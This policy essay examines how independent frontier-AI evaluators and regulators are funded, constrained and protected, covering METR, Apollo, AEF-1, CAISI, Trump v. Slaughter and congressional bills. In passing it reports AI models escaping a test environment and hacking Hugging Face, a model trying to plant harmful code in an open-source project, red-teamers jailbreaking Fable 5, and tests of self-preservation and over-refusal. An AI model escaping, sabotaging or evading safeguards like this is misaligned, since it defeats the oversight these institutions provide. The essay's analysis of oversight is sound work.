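METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR has said that this encourages it to keep relations "cordial". It has also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at such companies.

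METR criticised Anthropic in November 2026 despite these ties, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

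Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to the report, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It could also share its broadest conclusions about risk.

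Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap. His reason is respectable, and a company that only wanted to hide bad news would hardly have allowed the main conclusion to be published, but Anthropic itself decided which evidence was too dangerous to release.

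Redaction had mattered much less in an earlier assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Evaluators may have to leave more out of their reports when they see more of a developer's secrets.

METR's access has since grown. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

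### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

In mid-September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would also place evaluators inside the company. Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. When NPR asked about this, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not address the possible conflict of interest.

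Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. A large consulting firm could meet that condition because it has many other clients. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, is stricter. It says that evaluators placed inside a developer should have no other significant commercial business with that developer, a condition the consulting firm would probably not meet.

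The stricter test is better here. Accenture can afford to lose an evaluation contract, but a damaging report on Claude could also make it harder for Accenture's other teams to persuade businesses to adopt Claude. Nobody has shown that this influenced a finding. Anthropic could remove the doubt by choosing an evaluator that doesn't promote its products.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after an incident in which its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had investigated the incident on site for six days. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were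 often unreliable.

On 16 November OpenAI named four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable.

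Apollo's terms are stricter about what employees tell it. It can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of a report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence a worried engineer is most likely to provide.

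Staff may hesitate to talk to evaluators, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

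In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who have heard the accusation may be less willing to answer an assessor's questions.

### What AEF-1 asks about conflicts of interest

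The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 in December 2025 as a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists AEF-1 in its bibliography under authors who include Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules on their own conflicts of interest. New professions often start this way, but outsiders have good reason to examine the rules.

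Its main provisions on conflicts of interest work as follows.

- Section 2.2 concerns control. The developer whose system is under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Section 2.4 sets a general duty. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- Section 2.4(3) applies this duty to ownership, and covers equity stakes in the evaluator held by the developer's competitors.
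- Section 2.4(5) asks whether anyone working on the evaluation is at the same time working for the developer or a direct competitor.

Only the first of these can disqualify an evaluator. Under the others, the evaluator is asked to disclose a conflict to readers, who decide how much it matters.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's twelve members are closely tied to the industry through funding and staff. Billionaires who have invested in AI companies also fund charities, many of them connected to the effective altruism movement, and those charities fund evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

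Bak-Coleman applied METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He asked how readers would feel if oil companies' investors had funded those companies' evaluators. The comparison is fair as a question about the appearance of independence, but a diagram of donations can't show that a donor changed a finding. METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against such influence. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that private evaluators also face the same shortage of independent experts as government institutes.

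After the first post, people involved in the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed to AEF-1, which is the only response from them that he reports. This led to a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), in which he looked for gaps in the standard.

The clearest gap is that AEF-1's employment question covers only present jobs. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer was "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so the general duty to disclose worked in that case. It worked less well when a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR helped with a report that covered OpenAI, because the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. The journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily do the same.

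The ban on control covers only the developer under test, so a rival developer could control the evaluator, which would then have a reason to be too harsh. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

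Bak-Coleman also objected that no specific question would reveal shares given to a sister, or a donor's undisclosed stake in an AI company. The general duty could cover these, but only if the evaluator thinks to mention them.

His objection about future access is more fundamental, because disclosure doesn't remove an evaluator's fear of losing access. The Forum's September letter addresses this by calling for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering finding. But it also says that far more work is needed to put such conditions into effect, and developers haven't agreed to all of them.

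### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing a paying client | Dependence on access |
| Assignment by a neutral body | Competition between evaluators to be lenient | Few qualified teams; influence over the neutral body |
| Guaranteed time and access | Rushed tests; fear of exclusion from the next model | Disputes over what to publish |
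| Re-testing a sample | The chance that nobody notices a softened result | Findings that depend on judgement |
| Cooling-off period | Hope of a job with the developer | Past jobs and friendships |
| Right to publish | Suppression of bad news | Real secrets that need protection |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, about $10 million to $50 million each for the largest companies. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. This would suit evaluators that need fees but change less for METR, which already takes none. AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, audited Google DeepMind without pay, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Evaluators that refuse developers' money usually depend on donors, whom Bak-Coleman distrusts.

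Guaranteed access would help these nonprofits more. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends written terms that last several years and state how renewal works. An evaluator with three years of assured access could criticise this year's model without risking access to next year's. The terms would also need to set a minimum number of working days for testing, or a developer could meet them by allowing only four days.

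Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact them, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions matter to its conclusions. METR's November report largely included such a statement, but it still left readers without most of the important evidence. A referee with access to both the redacted and unredacted versions could also judge whether each redaction was necessary.

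A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from joining a developer soon after assessing it. Charnock and colleagues suggest such periods to protect developers' secrets, but the wait would also make a job offer less tempting. However, some talented people would refuse to become evaluators under this restriction. A milder rule would remove anyone discussing a job with a developer from that developer's evaluation.

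### How a clearinghouse would work

The Federation of American Scientists combines several of these remedies in its proposal for a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Payment and assignment would work much as they did in Gujarat, except that an administrator would pick the auditors unless the clearinghouse chose to assign them at random.

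If the clearinghouse had arranged SecureBio's test of Astra, OpenAI would have paid its fee before it knew who would examine the model. The clearinghouse would have appointed SecureBio or another accredited biology team and paid it the same amount whatever it found. If accreditation required 20 working days for such a test, OpenAI would have had to delay the launch or release the model before the audit was finished. The clearinghouse could also have paid a second team to repeat some of the tests and published both teams' results.

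Since the fees are optional, developers would keep some influence. Suppose five developers paid $20 million each. One that disliked its audit could leave, cutting the clearinghouse's income by a fifth, and the staff would know this when they assigned the next auditor. A commitment to pay for several years would weaken the threat. Koivula and Tlaie's percentage formula would stop developers from bargaining over the amount, but not from leaving.

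The clearinghouse would also be exposed to the political pressure that the Federation fears. An administration that could replace its head could remove a critical evaluator's accreditation or send the harshest evaluators to a developer it disliked. Anthropic might reasonably fear the latter after the events of 2026. A public draw from the list of accredited teams would make such interference harder to hide, but it would offer little protection in a field with only two qualified teams, because removing one from the list would decide the draw.

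## Laws that protect a public overseer

No statute protects CAISI, so in 2026 the administration was able to replace its director after four days, and reportedly to halt its reports, without asking Congress. Legal protections make such interference harder, but older regulators in nuclear power, offshore drilling and aviation had some of them and still failed at times. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down one of the most common protections.

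### What each protection is for

Making the overseer a separate agency removes it from the chain of command of a minister who promotes the industry. If CAISI left the Commerce Department, the commerce secretary could still lobby its director but could not give the director orders.

A fixed term with limits on dismissal protects an agency head from being fired over a finding. American laws of this kind usually allow removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A single nonrenewable term is safer still, because a head who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

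Funding a public overseer outside the yearly budget makes it harder for politicians to cut its money in response to its findings. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. The next year, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half, so this protection lasts only as long as legislators want it to.

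When the law compels developers to provide access, a public overseer need not fear that a developer will withhold its next model after an unfavorable report. The law has to state what the overseer may see, how quickly the developer must provide it, and the penalty for refusing.

A duty to publish would have changed CAISI's position more than anything else, because officials would have needed a legal reason to stop it from publishing. A law could, for instance, require the centre to release each assessment within 60 days, let it withhold only passages that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, and make it describe what it removed. Security concerns might then have justified cutting a hacking method from a report, but not withholding the whole report.

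Recusal rules take officials off cases in which they have a personal interest, and cooling-off rules delay their move to a company they have overseen. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that an offshore inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for, and then accepting, a job there. Under a recusal rule, a different inspector would have done those inspections.

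Written reasons and a right of appeal protect a developer from a punishment disguised as a safety decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most American agencies must give reasons that a court can review. Congress largely exempted export controls from that act, which is partly why Lutnick could impose them on Anthropic's models with so little explanation. Appeals do less against leniency, because a developer won't challenge a decision in its favour. A law would also have to require the overseer to explain publicly why it did not act on a serious finding.

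### Separating promotion from policing

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. In hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of its own researchers testified to doubts that the agency had played down. In 1974, a Senate committee's report on the reform bill cited growing criticism that the two roles conflicted. Congress abolished the commission that year. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five commissioners serve fixed terms, and moved promotion to another agency.

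In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) retained some of its predecessor's promotional attitude and had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. The NRC was only four years old, and many of its staff had come from that predecessor. Yet Kemeny's commission wanted to replace the five NRC commissioners with one administrator whom the president could dismiss, because it was more worried about weak management than about political interference.

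The NRC could still be lenient decades later. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of December for inspection, then let it run until the following February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner liner. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner money.

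The United States has had no reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but this is weak evidence that the 1974 split worked. Even if the chance of such an accident had stayed at 2 per cent a year, there would have been a 39 per cent chance of going 47 years without one. Individual decisions, such as the one on Davis-Besse, are better evidence of whether a regulator is independent.

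Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, a commission appointed by parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity. The regulators had not ordered TEPCO to prepare for one.

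Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the old agency in September 2012 and sits under the environment ministry. Parliament must approve its five commissioners, who serve five-year terms. The law also places restrictions on its staff moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, a decision that was very costly for the reactor's owner. This was its first refusal under the rules it adopted after the accident. By the end of that year, 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster had restarted.

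But the government could still get the policy it wanted. In 2023 it wanted to let some reactors run for more than 60 years, and the authority voted four to one to accept a change that moved the limit on a reactor's life into a law administered by the industry ministry. The authority's staff had discussed the change privately with that ministry months earlier. The dissenting commissioner, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that neither new science nor safety required the change.

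The US Minerals Management Service leased out the seabed, collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 people and causing the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. A presidential commission found that the pursuit of revenue had compromised safety, and that inspectors lacked the training and resources to oversee deep-water drilling. By October 2011 the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, had divided the service into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue.

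The presidential commission had wanted further changes, including a safety chief with a fixed term, but all three offices stayed under the interior secretary. In 2016 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the new safety bureau was still using investigation policies from before the disaster, and that its reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses.

Separation seems to have helped most in Japan, where the new authority also got stricter rules and could keep a reactor shut. The American offshore reform did much less because it removed a conflict of interest without supplying enough expertise. Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department could have a similarly modest effect if it still had about 30 staff and no power to demand a model.

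### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

In 1996, after a fatal crash, Congress removed promotion of the airline industry from the stated mission of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency was therefore largely free of a dual mandate when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the new aircraft still crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

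American law lets the FAA delegate safety checks to a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw a unit of about 1,500 people. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. A House committee reported in 2020 that 39 per cent of the employees who did such work and responded to a Boeing survey had perceived undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software.

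The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the aircraft, but it did not understand MCAS well enough to know that it should. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that ending its delegation of certification work to manufacturers would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

In 2020 Congress tightened supervision of the delegation with a law that gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees do the checks and forbade managers to interfere with them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and accident investigators named the FAA's ineffective oversight of Boeing as a contributing factor. The fault arose in manufacturing, not design, so the accident is not a direct test of the law, but it suggests the FAA was still too dependent on Boeing to catch the company's mistakes.

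An AI overseer would probably have to delegate too, because a developer's engineers know far more about a new model than outsiders do. The overseer could reduce the risk of delegating by employing enough experts to repeat the most important tests from scratch, since a legal right to reject the developer's results is little use to an agency that can only read them.

### What Trump v. Slaughter rules out

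President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in March 2025. The law required cause for removal, but she was told only that her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

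The ruling covers officials who exercise executive power, which includes making binding rules for private parties, judging cases against them and suing them in the government's name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Removal protections like the FTC's are now on "precarious legal footing" at dozens of agencies. The NRC's commissioners have the same kind of protection, and Trump had already fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. An American AI regulator with a protected head, modelled on the FTC or the NRC, would therefore probably be unconstitutional.

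The Court left some exceptions. On the same day, it upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal, citing the Reserve's distinct history, which a new AI agency could not claim. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes another exception, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

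The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a useful model for a public overseer. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. A similar office could test AI models and report to Congress without its head fearing dismissal by the president, but it could not order a developer to withdraw a model.

Congress might also be able to protect CAISI's director without moving CAISI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not decide whether Congress can limit the removal of "inferior officers", who work under someone such as a cabinet secretary. Earlier decisions allowed limits for inferior officers with narrow duties and no policymaking power. Under those decisions, Congress might well be able to protect a director who only tests models and publishes results, but the case for protection would be weaker if the director could license auditors or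 suspend a model.

Procedural rules are legally safer, since the Court has never questioned Congress's right to set general procedures. The Congressional Research Service lists several rules that could limit a president's influence over a commission, including Senate approval of its members, a quorum and a supermajority vote. These rules might also slow the commission or leave it unable to act.

These rules are better at preventing an overseer from being too harsh than from being too lenient. If a five-member commission needed four votes to restrict a model, two members who favoured the developer could block the restriction. A duty to publish helps guard against leniency, because the commission must release its findings even if its members can't agree on what to do.

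### The EU's AI Office

The European Union's overseer has much stronger powers than CAISI. The AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly, including through its source code, and make a developer restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

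The Office is less independent than these powers might suggest. It is part of the Commission department for digital policy, which also funds AI research and wants European businesses to use more AI. The AI Act gives the head of the Office no fixed term. The Act requires the national authorities that enforce its other rules to act independently and impartially, but for general-purpose models it relies on the Commission's own independence.

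EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. This should help the Office resist if a country such as France lobbies for Mistral. The rule does not help when the Commission's own industrial or trade policy favours a developer, because the commissioners responsible for that policy also take part in enforcement.

Some of the Act's procedures reduce this risk. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, which makes it harder for officials to claim they didn't know. A developer can respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. However, the Act does not require the Office to publish its evaluations. In early December 2026, the Office's enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how it will treat a developer that Europe wants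 to attract.

### The bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISI a basis in law, but its June text contains few protections. The commerce secretary would appoint the director for no fixed term. Testing would stay voluntary, and the director could choose whether to publish an assessment. The bill rules out any regulatory or enforcement power, and the CAISI section would expire after five years.

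The bill's confidentiality clause could even make publication harder. CAISI would need a developer's consent to publish any information the developer had given it. The clause does not obviously cover CAISI's own test results, but a developer could argue that it does when the model was unreleased and CAISI saw it only in confidence. The clause also bars governments from using the information to regulate the activity it relates to. This would encourage developers to be candid with CAISI but make it harder for anyone to act on what they said.

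Still, a legal basis would be worth having. It would prevent a future administration from quietly closing the centre, and give the director a right to join White House discussions of AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill authorises $20 million a year, double the maximum for 2026. Transformer found that a House rule had stopped members from proposing more. Congress would still have to vote for the money each year.

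The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, goes much further. It would require CAISI to license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that audit developers. Every developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to retain one. The developer would have to give its auditor access to unredacted records, systems and staff, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. For comparison, OpenAI's business brought Microsoft about $110 million a day in the three months to September 2026. A court could also order the developer to comply, which may matter more to a company that can easily afford the fine.

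The draft addresses several pressures on private auditors. CAISI would write conflict-of-interest rules, examine each auditor's funding and revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence. It could also order a second audit to check the first, much as engineers re-measured pollution in Gujarat. Employees who reported violations to regulators or Congress could win double back pay if their employer retaliated, which would make suppressed findings more likely to come out.

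But each developer would still choose its own auditor from the licensed list. The draft also shields auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they are guilty of wilful misconduct, which removes one of the stronger reasons to be thorough. Auditors would send their reports to CAISI and to any state attorney general who asked for them. The public would get only periodic summaries of findings across the industry, so a reader might learn that some developers had weak safeguards but not which ones.

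The draft would strengthen CAISI's position financially but not politically. It authorises $100 million a year for three years and lets the centre spend fees from developers and auditors without a further vote of Congress. The fees are compulsory, so a developer couldn't withdraw its money after a bad audit. But the commerce secretary would still appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and could revoke a critical auditor's licence.

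| Protection | EU AI Office | AI Security and Innovation Act (June text) | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agency | No, part of the Commission | No, part of NIST | No, part of the Commerce Department |
| Fixed term for its head | No | No | No |
| Funding | EU budget | Up to $20 million a year, if Congress votes for it | Up to $100 million a year, if Congress votes for it, plus fees |
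| Access to models | Compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory for licensed auditors |
| Publishing findings | Optional | Optional | Industry-wide summaries |
| Power to act on findings | Restrictions, withdrawal and fines | None | Referral to government lawyers, who can sue |

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills. The auditing rules moved to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would require licensed auditors only for "very large frontier developers". It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model by emergency order if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give a future order like the one against Fable 5 a proper legal basis, but the power would belong to the head of a department that promotes the industry.

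On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The court hearing would protect a developer from the kind of treatment Anthropic received in June. But a judge might struggle to decide in time, and without licences no public body would check whether an evaluator was independent. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic said a passage on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

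None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act unanimously in June, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no part of the package had reached the House floor by September. At that time, the FRONTIER Act was still awaiting a hearing. According to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would generally let states keep laws at least as protective as the federal one.

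Obernolte still hoped in late November to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill not passed by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a stronger bill in the House, but to override a veto they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, so a law that restricts developers and protects their overseer from the White House would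 probably need those Republican votes.

### Control, influence and talent

Roberts made the main democratic objection to protected agencies in his *Trump v. Slaughter* opinion. He argued that because voters can't remove a regulator, officials answer to the public only if the president can remove them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling gave the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown", Texas Public Radio reported.

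Roberts's argument is strong when an agency can ban a product that millions of people use, but much weaker when the agency only tests the product and publishes its findings, because voters need those findings to judge how their government acted. A law could therefore protect the testers and leave release decisions to an elected government, which would have to answer each serious finding in writing. A president could still release a model against the testers' advice, but the public would know about it.

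Independence can also reduce an overseer's influence. CAISI had little say over the order against Fable 5 even from inside the Commerce Department, and a separate office might have had less. Both the AI Security and Innovation Act and the draft Great American AI Act include a right to attend White House meetings, which would help, but officials could still make the decision elsewhere. A published finding is harder to ignore, so an office with few allies in government has even more need of a right to publish.

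The objection about talent is the hardest to answer with a statute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, pointed to the government's "dearth of technical expertise". The AI Security and Innovation Act would let CAISI hire up to 15 experts outside the usual pay rules, but it could pay them no more than the vice president's salary, which is far below what a leading developer can offer. Cooling-off rules would make these jobs even less attractive.

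The government could pay departing staff during a cooling-off period. Suppose ten of CAISI's roughly 30 staff left each year, and each received full pay, at $250,000 a year, during a six-month ban on joining a developer. This would cost $1.25 million a year, about 6 per cent of the $20 million in the bill. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a short cooling-off period need not be expensive. It could still deter researchers from joining CAISI if they fear that their skills would become outdated after six months away from the newest models.

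## Using several overseers with different interests

Every overseer of frontier AI has some tie to the developers it examines, and no law would remove all of them. Governments could instead rely on several overseers with different ties, so that one has a reason to report a fault that another would rather ignore.

Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of three overseers has a 40 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all three stay silent is

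0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216,

or 21.6 per cent. If the same tie makes them act alike, the chance is 60 per cent, no better than with one overseer, and adding a hundred more with that tie would not help. Two overseers with unrelated ties would both stay silent only 36 per cent of the time. Differing interests therefore matter more than a high count.

Real overseers are neither fully independent of one another nor certain to act alike. If a shared tie decided the outcome in half of all cases and the three overseers acted independently in the rest, they would all stay silent about 41 per cent of the time. METR is funded by donations and AISI by taxes, but both need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model, so the fear of losing access could silence both. A court that can order a company to hand over documents would add more to this pair than another institute with voluntary access.

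Extra overseers also make it riskier for any one of them to stay silent about a fault. In the independent case, an overseer that says nothing faces a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the other two will report the fault. However, it is harmed by its silence only if outsiders later discover that it knew.

### AISI's tests of Fable 5

AISI owns no shares in Anthropic and sells no rival model. On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote that the team had got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Davies as reporting "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass.

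AISI published this before Amazon took its finding to the White House. Two overseers with different interests had found weaknesses in the same safeguards, so it is less likely that Amazon invented the problem to hurt a competitor. But Davies's post did not show how much the answers would help an attacker who already had other tools. It is also consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal bypass.

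In the summer, AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to slip harmful code into an open-source project outside the test. Weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model.

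On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is an alternative to retaliation, which the timing might suggest. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, so either the policy was not entirely consistent or American testers had already finished with that model.

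AISI kept publishing while its access was in doubt. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's list of publications. The White House reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times. AISI's conduct is good evidence that a foreign institute can stay candid under pressure. The episode also showed that another country's government can cut off an institute's access even when the institute has no dispute with a developer.

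### Rival developers

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results on 27 August. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other. Anthropic's team looked for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) judged that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests.

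OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were very good at following system instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests of whether they made up facts.

The praise is the most credible part, because each company had a commercial reason to withhold it. The criticism needs more care, even if both teams were honest. Anthropic used a text-only set-up built for Claude, which almost certainly caused the clear errors with tools that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6 per cent of transcripts. Claude also graded the answers, though usually without being shown which model had written them. OpenAI found that its automatic grader had made mistakes in one jailbreak test, and Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for them.

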